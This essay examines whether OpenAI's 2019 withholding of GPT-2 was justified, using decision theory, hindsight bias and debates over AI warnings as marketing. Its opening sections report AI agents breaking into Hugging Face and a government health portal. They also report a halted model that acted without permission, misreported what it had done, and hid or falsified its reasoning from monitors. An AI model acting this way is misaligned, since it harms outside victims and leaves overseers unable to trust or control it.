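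OpenAI's agents, programs that use a model to carry out long tasks on their own, attacked Hugging Face, one of the companies that had followed OpenAI's example in 2019 by keeping some models private. In June an agent also breached an Australian government portal for health-insurance data, and the government did not learn of it until September, Information Age reported in *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (November 2026). By mid-October OpenAI had published 19 cases of misbehaving agents, according to Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (October 2026).

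When OpenAI told the public in July about a rogue hacker agent, Thickstun replied with *Be skeptical of OpenAI’s rogue hacker agent story*, which begins with the GPT-2 announcement of 14 February 2019. He argued that when OpenAI proclaims how dangerous its AI is, investors hear how powerful it is. That is a good reason to check the details of the company's account, but a much weaker reason to doubt that the incidents took place, because they had victims who could contradict OpenAI. The three-month delay in disclosing the Australian breach also counts against his theory, since a company that regarded such stories as good advertising would have had little reason to wait.

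On 28 September OpenAI went further and halted the release of a finished model, GPT-6.1 Astra. It had planned to launch the model in October, according to *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns* (Zeff, 2026) in the Wall Street Journal. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, told Zeff that the model was less honest with users than its predecessor about what it had and hadn't done. It was also more inclined to press on without permission, she said, sometimes using outside tools when that might be unsafe. OpenAI had paused training of its most advanced models the week before, according to *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026).

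OpenAI withheld GPT-6.1 Astra because the model did not work as intended, and it named the tests on which the model had got worse. In 2019, by contrast, it had withheld GPT-2 because it feared that people would misuse a working model. OpenAI announced the Astra decision the day before AI executives were due to meet President Trump, so a determined cynic could still question its motives.

Several scientists welcomed OpenAI's decision to halt the rollout in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out*. Andrea Baronchelli, who studies complex systems at City St George's, University of London, found the debate odd, since nobody would ask whether a carmaker should sell a car whose brakes sometimes fail. He added that OpenAI had not published enough to show how likely the model was to cause harm. Fazl Barez of Oxford wanted independent oversight of such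 decisions. Denis Newman-Griffis of Sheffield was the least impressed, saying that the more AI companies talk about slowing down, the less change we see. In November OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra.

That month Mills (2026) described debates inside the two companies in an Axios report, *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, citing more than two dozen sources. Many employees no longer believed the most powerful internal models could ever be safely released. Some wanted to keep such models for internal use, and others wanted to stop training new ones. The sources said some models had hidden their reasoning or written misleading versions of it for the people monitoring them. Several employees feared that executives would put profit first. The accounts are anonymous, and outsiders can't check them. But they aren't official marketing, since some of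 the criticism is of the executives who would have approved it.

Mills also noted that unreleased models had caused some of the worst incidents, including the attack on Hugging Face. An Anthropic spokesperson told Mills, "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe." The model OpenAI withheld in 2019 only produced text when someone prompted it, but by 2026 a model withheld from the public could break into another organization's system while its developer was using it internally.

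OpenAI feared in 2019 that people would use GPT-2's text to deceive others, and an agent that breaks into a government portal seven years later has no bearing on whether that was likely. The events of 2026 do support Anthropic's April claims that models were becoming very good at attacking software and that a generally well-behaved model might on rare occasions do something reckless. They give less support to Anthropic's main reason for withholding Mythos Preview, that attackers would exploit general access, because most of the known break-ins happened while developers or official testers were running the models, with no criminals involved.

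The events support warnings of human extinction even less. They make one premise of those warnings more believable, that developers can temporarily lose control of a capable system. But the damage was limited, and people noticed the incidents and dealt with them, so further argument is needed to show that such a loss of control could lead to extinction.

### Whether the warnings are marketing

In September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, resigned from Anthropic and accused the company of "gambling with our lives". His former colleague Evan Hubinger put the chance that AI would wipe out humanity within a decade above 10%. Both statements received wide coverage, and the argument about publicity that had followed OpenAI's 2019 announcement started again on a larger scale.

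Pitcher (2026), in *AI alarmism is all too human*, wrote that whenever AI slips out of the news, somebody from the industry says it will kill us all, because scare stories help to attract investment. Jones (2026), in *Tech Bros Cry Wolf*, called the practice "criti-hype", meaning exaggerated self-criticism that advertises a product's power. Jones was writing for Pull The Plug, a group that campaigns against harms from AI, and he feared that talk of extinction draws attention away from ordinary harms such as copyright theft. He also wrote that none of the industry's alarms, including loss of control, had come to pass. But by 8 October, when his article appeared, companies had already disclosed several cases of briefly losing control of their models. Futrelle (2026), in *Time Has Run Out for AI Risk Deniers*, treated such reports as grounds for fear and aggressive regulation.

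A week later, the blogger and psychiatrist Scott Alexander gave the fullest answer to the marketing charge in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (2026). He rejects three motives that critics attribute to the companies: exaggerating the power of their products, distracting from present harms, and hoping for regulations that only large firms could meet.

His first argument is that experts with nothing to sell are equally worried. In a survey of 1,580 researchers who had presented work at major AI conferences, mostly academics, more than half put the chance of human extinction or something similarly bad at 10% or higher. Others risked or gave up money to speak. Daniel Kokotajlo risked about $2 million in OpenAI shares when he refused to sign an agreement not to criticise the company, and Coxon probably gave up millions. Yann LeCun, who mocked OpenAI in 2019 and is still unworried, runs an AI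 company worth $3 billion, so if a financial interest discredits an opinion, it should discredit LeCun's too.

The second argument is that Dario Amodei can't have adopted his beliefs about AI risk to promote Anthropic, because he held them years before he founded it. He was discussing the danger of superintelligence in 2013, when he did not work in technology and neither OpenAI nor Anthropic existed. In 2017, as an OpenAI employee, he talked publicly about the risk that competing companies would neglect safety, and he hired an adviser to work on how they might cooperate.

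Alexander's last argument is that such plots would be incredibly dumb. A company that tells customers its product might be uncontrollable takes a risk and attracts unwelcome attention from politicians. This argument is plausible but weaker than his other two, because people do dumb things fairly often and the attention can still be profitable. Anthropic's valuation rose after the Mythos announcement.

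Together, the first two arguments make it very unlikely that the leaders of these companies invented their fears. They don't show that the fears are accurate, or that the companies never time or phrase a warning for effect. OpenAI's handling of reporters in 2019 is a reminder that sincere people can still seek publicity. Alexander's defence includes a description of Amodei at OpenAI as anxious to the point of paranoia and constantly insisting that their work was too dangerous to release. This is good evidence that Amodei meant it, but it also fits someone likely to raise false alarms. Critics who bring up his part in the GPT-2 decision would do better to accuse him of raising false alarms than of lying.

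*We're all going to die, but not from AI*, Philip Ball's article in the November 2026 issue of Prospect, argues that technology companies have imposed on the public a myth of geniuses building machines beyond ordinary understanding. Ball says journalists, who have few resources for questioning scientists, assume that the people who make AI must know best. He doesn't accuse anyone of lying, and thinks the companies have spread the myth so successfully that they now seem to believe it themselves. Evidence that Amodei was sincere in 2013 therefore doesn't refute his argument.

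Alexander's survey is more of a problem for Ball, because most of those researchers work outside the companies. Ball could answer that they have absorbed the same story, but then it is hard to say what would count against his view. His own article also mentions warnings from outside the industry, including a 2014 book by the philosopher Nick Bostrom and repeated statements by Stephen Hawking. Ball could more easily defend the more modest claim that the industry amplified a story it did not invent.

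His argument about expertise is stronger. Someone who builds language models knows a lot about what they can do today, but much less about how governments, companies and armies would respond to a far more capable system. A figure such as Hubinger's 10% depends on both kinds of knowledge. Journalists are right to ask where the number comes from, and they could do so without first deciding whether the speaker is trying to sell something.

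The charge that a warning is really marketing is strongest when a company makes a vague claim about the power of a model that nobody else can examine, as OpenAI largely did with GPT-2 in February 2019. It is weaker against the warnings about Mythos Preview, because outsiders could check some of the evidence. It is weaker still against the halted release of GPT-6.1 Astra, because companies rarely promote a product by saying it is less honest than the last one. It is weakest against people who resigned or who spoke to reporters without permission.

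### Whether GPT-2 changed anyone's mind

People cite GPT-2 in arguments about AI, but that doesn't show that it made them less willing to believe later warnings. Marcus and Thickstun used the story to support a suspicion about companies' incentives that doesn't depend on it. The Hacker News commenter listed GPT-2 among several grievances. Sacks was already blaming a funded campaign months before Mythos Preview existed. In each case, the distrust may have come before the example. Some people cite GPT-2 for the opposite purpose, as an early warning about the machine-written junk that now fills social media.

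The behaviour of officials and companies gives some indirect evidence that GPT-2 did not badly damage trust in later warnings. Apple, Google and Microsoft joined Anthropic's programme in April 2026, and Reuters' *Anthropic opens powerful Mythos AI model to public* (2026) mentions the US government among those with early access. A loss of trust would have mattered most in these organisations, and they did not ignore Anthropic's warning. However, they could examine the model themselves, so they needed less trust than an ordinary voter would. They might also have acted sooner or done more without GPT-2.

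Legislators had less opportunity to check. The discussion thread *OpenAI Scraps Rollout of New Model over Safety Concerns* (lamplighter, 2026) includes a post by the American senator Chris Van Hollen, who welcomed OpenAI's decision in September but complained that without mandatory standards "we're just trusting the AI giants to do the right thing". He had earlier asked OpenAI to reconsider releasing GPT-6 Astra and was still waiting for answers. His distrust of OpenAI made him want more caution. He may not be typical of legislators, but his example shows that someone can distrust an AI company and still believe the danger is real.

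Jones claims that exaggerated warnings have left citizens unsure what to believe. He may be right, but he gives no measurement, and the effect would be difficult to isolate. Within a few months in 2026, people heard about Mythos, rogue agents, resignations and a halted release, any of which could have changed their opinions.

An experiment could separate the causes. Researchers would tell a randomly chosen half of the participants about GPT-2, then show everyone the same new warning about an AI model and ask whether they believed it. The number of participants needed depends on how much hearing about GPT-2 is expected to reduce belief. In the earlier updating example, a single uneventful warning of a 5% risk lowered an ideal listener's trust from 50% to 49%. If the share of people who believe the new warning fell by the same amount, researchers would need about 39,000 people in each group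 to have an 80% chance of detecting the drop at the usual 5% significance level. If the share fell to 34%, as trust did in that example after a vague warning that might have meant 5% or 90%, about 145 in each group would be enough.

A modest survey could therefore detect the large loss of trust that critics often describe, but it would probably miss the small loss that a careful listener should feel. The researchers should also give a third group an accurate account of what OpenAI wrote in 2019. If only the people who read the slogan became more sceptical, the slogan would be causing the loss of trust, rather than what OpenAI wrote.

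## Was withholding GPT-2 justified by what was known in 2019?

When OpenAI withheld GPT-2 in February 2019, it did not know how much harm the model would do. Many people who cite the case against later warnings argue that OpenAI was wrong because little harm followed. That is an *ex post* judgment, based on how things turned out, whereas an *ex ante* judgment is based on what people knew when they decided. Someone who insures a house that doesn't burn down loses the premium but has not made a mistake, and a laboratory may likewise have had good reason to hold back a model that proved fairly harmless.

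In hindsight, withholding GPT-2 achieved little, since no wave of misuse followed the full model's public release. It is harder to judge whether the decision was justified given what was known in 2019, partly because OpenAI never published an estimate of how likely serious misuse was or how much of it a delay would prevent.

### A doctor with three drugs

Philosophers often discuss this problem through an example that Frank Jackson published in 1991 and Michael Zimmerman adapted in *Living with Uncertainty* (2008). Jill, a doctor, has three drugs she could give her patient John for a minor but not trivial skin complaint. Drug B would certainly cure him partially. Of drugs A and C, one would cure him completely and the other would kill him, but she can't tell from her evidence which is which. The values below are Zimmerman's, as set out in Smith's *The “Prospective View” of Obligation* (2011).

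| Choice | Possible results and their values | Expected value | Actual value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drug A | 50% complete cure (50), 50% death (−100) | −25 | 50 |
| Drug B | Certain partial cure (40) | 40 | 40 |
| Drug C | 50% complete cure (50), 50% death (−100) | −25 | −100 |
| No drug | Certain permanent illness (0) | 0 | 0 |

The expected value is the sum of each possible result multiplied by its probability, so for drug A it is 0.5 × 50 + 0.5 × (−100) = −25. Jill should obviously give drug B. Drug A would have been better, and she knew from the start that one of the other two drugs would be, but pointing this out afterwards is no criticism of her.

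Zimmerman uses the case to argue against what he calls the Objective View, that a person ought to do whatever is in fact best. He says a conscientious person never deliberately does what she believes to be wrong. A conscientious Jill would give drug B, even though that is certainly wrong on the Objective View, so he concludes that this view must be mistaken. He prefers the Prospective View, on which she ought to choose the option with the greatest expected value given her evidence.

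On the Prospective View, what Jill ought to do depends on the evidence available to her rather than on what she believes. In another version of the case, drug A would in fact be best for John, Jill believes that drug B would be, and her evidence favours drug C. She ought to give him drug C. A doctor who sincerely misreads the evidence has therefore still chosen wrongly, though she may not deserve blame. Likewise, showing that OpenAI's staff were honestly afraid would not be enough to justify withholding GPT-2.

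Some philosophers still think that whether an act is wrong depends on the actual circumstances, not on anyone's beliefs or evidence about them. Graham (2021) tentatively defends this view in *Subjective versus Objective Moral Wrongness*. On this view, OpenAI acted wrongly if publishing GPT-2 at once would have been better, however sensible its decision was. Objectivists can also explain Jill's choice. A conscientious person cares about how badly she might go wrong, so she may accept the small wrong of a partial cure to avoid a 50% chance of killing someone.

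Both sides would give Jill the same advice and neither would blame her for taking it, so the dispute over GPT-2 is mostly about whether to call a sensible but unnecessary precaution right, or wrong but excusable. Zimmerman quotes the philosopher W. D. Ross, who thought that people often disagree about an act because one judges it by the facts and the other by what the person acting believed. Some of the quarrel over GPT-2 is like that. But a laboratory that still has to decide can use only the ex ante standard, because it doesn't yet know whether its model will be misused.

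Smith raises a difficulty that fits OpenAI's position better than Jill's case does. Harry, another doctor, has a patient with a tremor. He can leave it untreated or prescribe one of two treatments. He knows the possible outcomes but has no idea how likely each one is. Without treatment, the worst outcome is that the tremor continues and the patient loses the use of a foot, which Smith values at −30. With the treatments, the patient could lose the use of a hand, and Smith values the worst outcomes at −110 and −160. A reliable senior colleague tells Harry that leaving the tremor untreated does not have the highest expected value, but doesn't tell him which treatment does.

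Smith thinks a conscientious Harry would still leave the tremor alone to avoid the risk of a terrible result, even though he would know this was wrong on the Prospective View. So if Zimmerman's argument against the Objective View worked, it would also defeat his own view. It would seem to support choosing the option whose worst result is least bad, but a case involving a doctor who knew even less than Harry would undermine that rule too. Smith concludes that the argument can't establish any of these views. According to Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, Zimmerman significantly revised his account in response.

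In February 2019, OpenAI could list the possible misuses of GPT-2 but had little idea how likely they were. Avoiding the worst case is an understandable response. As a general policy, though, it gives too much power to whoever can imagine the worst outcome, since a laboratory can describe a disaster for almost any model. OpenAI also had some evidence about the probabilities and could have collected more.

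### How knowing the result distorts the judgment

People find it hard to ignore what happened next, even when they try to judge a decision by what was known at the time. The psychologist Baruch Fischhoff showed this in *Hindsight ≠ Foresight* (1975). In one experiment, he gave students a short account of an 1814 war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal and asked how likely each of four outcomes had been. Students who weren't told the outcome put the chance of a British victory at 34% on average, while those told that the British had won put it at 57%. Another group, told that the Gurkhas had won, put the chance of a Gurkha victory at 38%, compared with 21% among students who weren't told the outcome.

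In further experiments, Fischhoff told people an outcome and asked them to answer as they would have without knowing it, or as other students who didn't know it would. Their estimates still leaned towards that outcome, and they were largely unaware of its influence. Someone who knows that GPT-2 caused little trouble will probably overestimate how predictable this was in February 2019. The bias can also favour OpenAI, if readers who know about later influence campaigns come to feel that they were inevitable.

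A person can also get the probabilities right and still rate a decision lower because it turned out badly. Jonathan Baron and John Hershey tested this in five studies with undergraduates, reported in *Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation* (1988). In one case, a heart condition had forced a 55-year-old man to stop work. An operation would relieve his pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but 8% of patients died from it. His doctor decided to operate. Participants read a version in which the operation succeeded and, separately, one in which the man died. They rated the decision each time on a seven-point scale from −3 (incorrect and inexcusable) to +3 (clearly correct, with the opposite decision inexcusable).

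On those figures, the operation was a good bet. A 92% chance of five more years and an 8% chance of losing ten gives an average gain of 3.8 years, before counting the relief from pain. The doctor had the same information in both versions, yet participants rated the decision as better when the man lived. In other studies, people also rated a decision-maker as less competent after a bad result. When Baron and Hershey asked, most participants said they shouldn't take results into account, but they did so anyway.

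Baron and Hershey's participants were given the 8% figure. People judging OpenAI have no such number, so both biases could affect them more. Caviola and colleagues found a similar effect with warnings, which even judges and lawyers rated as less justified if no harm followed.

The result is sometimes relevant, however. The participants in the heart study knew everything the doctor knew, so they learned nothing about the doctor's judgment from the man's death. OpenAI's critics had not seen what its staff had seen, so for them the lack of notable harm after GPT-2's release is weak evidence that the staff overestimated the danger.

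### A rule for deciding whether to withhold

A simple rule makes the ex ante question more precise. A developer should withhold a model when

p × e × L > C + (1 − p) × K

Here p is the chance of serious misuse if the developer publishes, L is the damage that misuse would do, and e is the share of the damage that withholding would prevent. Their product is the damage the developer can expect to prevent. C is the loss from the delay, such as research that nobody can do in the meantime, and K is the credibility cost, the loss of belief in later warnings. Withholding causes C in any case but causes K only if the harm doesn't appear, so the rule multiplies K by 1 − p.

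Suppose p is 2%, L is $500 million and C is $1 million. These invented figures illustrate the rule and are not estimates for GPT-2. The expected damage is then $10 million, and the decision depends on e and K.

| Share of damage prevented (e) | Expected damage prevented | Withholding is justified if K is below |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | $2 million | about $1.02 million |
| 15% | $1.5 million | about $510,000 |
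| 10% | $1 million | never, since the benefit only equals the cost of delay |
| 5% | $500,000 | never, even if K is zero |

The fear of misuse is the same in every row, but withholding makes sense only in the first two. Because the rule multiplies p, e and L, halving a precaution's effectiveness weakens the case for it as much as halving the danger would. The case for withholding GPT-2 therefore depended on how effective withholding would be as well as on how dangerous the model was. If K is $1 million, a precaution that prevents 20% of the damage is worth taking once the chance of serious misuse reaches about 2%, while one that prevents 5% requires a chance of nearly 8%.

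For GPT-2, e depended mainly on how soon somebody else would publish an equivalent. Suppose that misuse would have been spread evenly over three years. If others had caught up in two months, one of the faster predictions made in February, withholding would have prevented about 6% of it. The actual delay was about six months, which would have prevented 17%. If half of the misuse would have come from governments and companies that could train their own model and were not delayed, the 17% falls to about 8%.

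With the invented costs above, 17% is enough to justify withholding if K is below about $680,000, but 6% and 8% are not enough at any K. Reasonable people in February 2019 could therefore have disagreed about withholding GPT-2 even if they agreed about how dangerous it was. The estimates would be higher if detectors or better-prepared platforms made GPT-2 less useful to abusers by the time it came out, and lower if the smaller public versions were already good enough for most abusers.

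The formula leaves out a benefit that OpenAI's staff had in mind, practice for more dangerous models, which can be added to the left-hand side. If withholding prevented only 5% of the damage, the practice would have to be worth more than $500,000 plus 98% of the credibility cost. Its value is hard to estimate because the practice was meant to make future precautions easier, but a false alarm makes them harder. A laboratory that relies on this benefit should also say so prominently when it explains its decision, since otherwise it is presenting practice as protection.

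### What waiting is worth

OpenAI's Miles Brundage gave a further reason for delay in 2019 when he called publication irreversible. The economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher analysed this kind of choice in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974). In their example, a planner can develop a piece of wild land now or wait. Development is permanent, but a planner who preserves the land can still develop it later. If the planner may learn more about the land's value in the meantime, keeping the choice open has a value of its own. Arrow and Fisher showed that this holds even for a planner who cares only about the average result and not about risk.

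Weights are like the land because a developer can publish them later but can't recall copies once they are out. Suppose, again with invented figures, that publishing a model brings $10 million in benefits but has a 10% chance of also causing $60 million in damage. Publishing at once is worth $4 million on average ($10 million minus 10% of $60 million), so it is better than never publishing. Now suppose that a $1 million pause would reveal for certain whether the model was harmful. The developer would then publish only if the model was safe, so waiting is worth $8 million on average (90% of $10 million, minus $1 million for the pause). That is $4 million more than publishing at once, even though the model is probably safe.

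This advantage depends on the developer learning something during the pause and on nobody else publishing an equivalent model before it ends. If the pause would reveal a harmful model only one time in five, the information is worth $1 million, which only covers the cost of the pause. If the pause would reveal everything but somebody else is more than 80% likely to publish an equivalent model first, the developer should not wait, because the damage will usually happen anyway.

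Both conditions were doubtful for GPT-2. OpenAI could watch how people used the smaller versions and have partners test the larger ones, but it could not observe criminal use of a model it had not released. Others were likely to replicate the model, though nobody knew when. Waiting was therefore most valuable in the first few months, and it lost its value on 22 August, when the Brown University students published their near-equivalent. OpenAI could still keep its own weights private after that, but doing so no longer kept open the choice of whether such a model should be public.

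A public warning is also hard to take back. OpenAI could publish the weights later, as it did, but it couldn't retract the phrase "too dangerous to release" once other people were using it. The argument for delaying publication is therefore also an argument for delaying a press campaign, at least until there is better evidence for the warning.

### Withholding, explaining, briefing and keeping to the schedule

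OpenAI's withholding of GPT-2 involved several decisions, some better than others. Brundage, Jack Clark and Amanda Askell discussed them on the day of the announcement in the 80,000 Hours podcast interview *Askell, Brundage & Clark on whether policy has a hope*. Later events could not have influenced their account, but they were also defending a decision their employer had just made.

The best argument for withholding the weights is that the precaution had few drawbacks and OpenAI could end it at any time. Brundage stressed in the interview that a trained model is easy to copy and that GPT-2 could produce coherent text much faster than people can. A developer that is unsure how people will use such a model has some reason to pause, and researchers had the smallest version and the paper in the meantime.

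However, OpenAI made the precaution less effective by publishing a description of its method on the day it withheld the model. By November, Solaiman and colleagues accepted that secrecy could no longer be the strategy, because OpenAI had described the model and motivated people could replicate it. That description had been public since February. Withholding the paper too would have been more effective, but it would have harmed science much more.

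Howard set out the case for release the next day, but his answer to whether OpenAI should publish was "Frankly, I don't know". His uncertainty was reasonable given the evidence at the time. A pause of a few months was defensible, but only narrowly, and publishing after a short period of outside testing would have been just as defensible.

Once OpenAI had decided to withhold GPT-2, it was right to explain why. Brundage pointed out in the interview that other researchers had withheld models and code before. OpenAI's decision was new because it explicitly cited misuse and was announced to start a debate. Askell added that if a laboratory is open about its intentions, even people who disagree can see roughly how it reached its decision. A laboratory that quietly kept its best model might have avoided ridicule, but outsiders could not have told whether its motive was caution or commercial secrecy.

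It is less clear whether anyone needed the warning. Shevlane and Dafoe note that a warning is redundant when a technology has a single, obvious misuse, and faking text is an obvious use for a text generator. But Howard observed that researchers had been warning about language models for some time and that people tend not to take such things seriously until they see them happen. GPT-2's samples did get people's attention. The fault was in the wording, since OpenAI gave no probability of harm and no date for releasing the full model.

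Briefing the press is the hardest part to defend. Clark compared GPT-2 to a lawn mower that sometimes drips oil on the lawn. He said most manufacturers would not lead their press strategy with the leak, then added, "That's sort of what we did here." OpenAI knew that journalists thought the harms of technology received too little coverage. It hoped that giving them a story about those harms, from a company willing to talk about them, would lead to a better discussion.

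It is difficult to put all the blame for the headlines on journalists, because OpenAI chose to lead with the danger. That choice doesn't show that OpenAI was insincere, since a company that only wanted admiration would have led with the model's sample story about unicorns. But unlike a manufacturer announcing an oil leak, which has seen the defect and can say how often it occurs, OpenAI had seen no misuse and could not say how often it would happen. It was reasonable to want a discussion of possible harms, but not to start one in the general press before independent researchers had examined the model.

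OpenAI also kept to its schedule for more than two months after the Brown students published their model. Withholding the full model could prevent almost no misuse in that time, so under the decision rule even a small harm from delay would outweigh the benefit. OpenAI said it wanted to provide an example of a complete staged release. The delay did little damage, because researchers who needed a model of that size could download another. But continuing a precaution after it has stopped working sets a poor example, and OpenAI would have taught other laboratories more by ending it early and explaining why.

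### Quieter ways to do it

OpenAI could have taken much the same precaution with less publicity. The simplest way would have been to publish the paper and the smallest model, and say that the larger versions would follow within six months, after outside groups had tested them. Software companies often release products in stages without attracting much notice. Researchers would still have had to wait, but they would have had a date to plan around, and the announcement would not have made the model sound like a weapon.

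Shevlane and Dafoe say that a laboratory can separately release basic insights, detailed results, code, data, trained models and easy-to-use tools. They also suggest that researchers could favour defence by preparing and publishing protective tools first, or by sharing some knowledge only with other scientists. OpenAI released its first detector in May. If it had delayed announcing GPT-2 until the detector was ready and had shown it to the large social-media companies first, the people best placed to respond would have had a head start. An interface that returned text without releasing the weights would have let many more people test GPT-2, although OpenAI would have had to pay for the computing and watch for abuse.

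Under the decision rule, withholding a model is easier to justify without a dramatic public warning. The credibility cost, K, comes mainly from such a warning, so a developer that doesn't issue one has a K near zero. In the first invented example, withholding would then be justified if it prevented more than 10% of the damage, whereas with a K of $1 million it would have to prevent nearly 20%. A quieter announcement might also have raised e, if Clark is right that some groups built their own GPT-2 to prove OpenAI wrong.

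A quiet release would have started less debate about publication, and starting that debate was one of OpenAI's main aims. Staff who thought the field needed to change its habits before more capable models arrived could reasonably accept some ridicule in exchange. That is a reason to discuss publication norms publicly, but OpenAI could have done so in a separate announcement, without tying the discussion to a particular model and a list of crimes it might enable.

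### What the participants said later

Clark's 2024 retrospective is the most detailed judgment by anyone who took part in the decision. He says OpenAI foresaw the misuses but not their timing, and explains this with the financial traders' saying that a market can stay irrational longer than an investor can stay solvent. Predicting the direction correctly is of little use to someone who has to get the timing right. Clark also calls it a big problem to justify policy today with risks that exist only in an imagined future.

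He also thinks OpenAI ran too few experiments. It warned that people would use GPT-2 to impersonate others, for instance, but ran no experiment to support this. The comparison of machine-written and real news articles, by contrast, gave the discussion some factual basis. His criticism about experiments is more damaging than his remarks about timing, which rely on hindsight. Before the announcement, OpenAI could have seen that its evidence was thin and run a survey like the first Cornell one.

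Clark's other main regret is about control. To be cautious, he doubles a public estimate that GPT-2 cost about $50,000 to train in 2019. By his rough arithmetic, training it in 2024 would have cost $250, or $500 with the same doubling. He concludes that nobody can control a technology that becomes more than a hundred times cheaper in five years. This is a good argument against withholding such a model indefinitely, which OpenAI never proposed, but a weaker one against a pause of a few months, since prices fall much less in that time.

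Clark also drew political lessons. By 2024 he increasingly disagreed with proposals to license AI development or pause it worldwide, partly because governments rarely give back powers. He preferred a few measures that would be useful however the technology developed. One of them was in the GPT-2 announcement, although he had forgotten it. OpenAI had suggested that governments monitor AI's effects on society and measure how fast its capabilities were progressing. Whether it was sound to withhold GPT-2 depended on whether people would misuse it, but this recommendation would have been sound either way.

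He wrote that significant regulation might still become necessary if AI kept improving as he and others expected, and that he wasn't sure anyone had calculated what it would cost. He also worried that people making confident claims about the models of 2024, himself included, might be repeating the errors of 2019.

Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist and another signatory of the GPT-2 announcement, instead came to favor secrecy. When OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023 with hardly any technical detail, he told Fortune (2023) that the secrecy was mainly due to competition. That same week, he told The Verge of OpenAI's earlier openness, "We were wrong. Flat out, we were wrong" (quoted in another Fortune article, 2023). He reasoned that AI would eventually become extremely powerful.

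A month later, he gave a more balanced account in Stanford eCorner's *Open-Source vs. Closed-Source AI* (2023). He accepted that open models prevent power from concentrating in the companies that build AI, but said it would be irresponsible to open very powerful future models. He also said that the models of the time were not that capable, although OpenAI had already stopped publishing them.

Sutskever's remarks don't show that the 2019 decision was right, though they are sometimes useful to people who want to defend it. He was talking about OpenAI's general policy and future systems. If he didn't think the models of 2023 were especially powerful, he can hardly have thought GPT-2 was. He gave competition as the main reason for keeping GPT-4's details secret, so his safety argument for secrecy also suited the company's business.

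### When "justified at the time" is a fair defence

"It was justified by what we knew" is a fair defence of an unnecessary precaution only if the estimate behind the precaution was reasonable and other people can check that estimate. Almost anyone who takes an unnecessary precaution can offer this defence. If it were always enough, no precaution could be a mistake, and a laboratory could withhold whatever it liked by describing a frightening possibility.

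An estimate is reasonable if it fits the evidence, as Zimmerman's second case with Jill illustrates, and strong feelings don't make up for a poor fit. The estimate also has to cover how well the precaution will work. Clark warns in his retrospective against forecasting from inside one's own circle, where it is easy to imagine what a skilled colleague could do with a model and assume that criminals would do the same. A laboratory can correct for this by asking people who study fraud or propaganda for their estimates before sharing its own.

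Making an estimate checkable mostly means writing it down in advance. To use invented numbers, OpenAI could have said in February 2019 that it saw a 2% chance of serious misuse within a year of release, expected others to publish an equivalent model in about four months, and would release the full model in August unless its partners found that ordinary users could run a convincing campaign with it. The real numbers might have been embarrassing by the end of the year, but critics could have challenged specific figures in February, and by August everyone could have seen which parts had held up.

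Such a record would have protected OpenAI as well. Fischhoff's students couldn't reconstruct what they would have thought without knowing the outcome, and people who took part in a decision are unlikely to do much better several years later. OpenAI's hedged announcement is enough to show that its staff were careful and didn't claim to know more than they did, but not that their estimate was a good one, because they never published it.

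The same standard applies to laboratories that publish. Zimmerman describes a careless Jill who throws a cloth over the three drugs, reaches underneath and picks one at random for John. Even if he recovers, she has treated him badly. A laboratory that releases a model without estimating the risk can't cite the absence of harm as proof that it decided well. Critics who said in February 2019 that GPT-2 was harmless were more accurate about its effects than OpenAI was, but most of them had not tested the large model.
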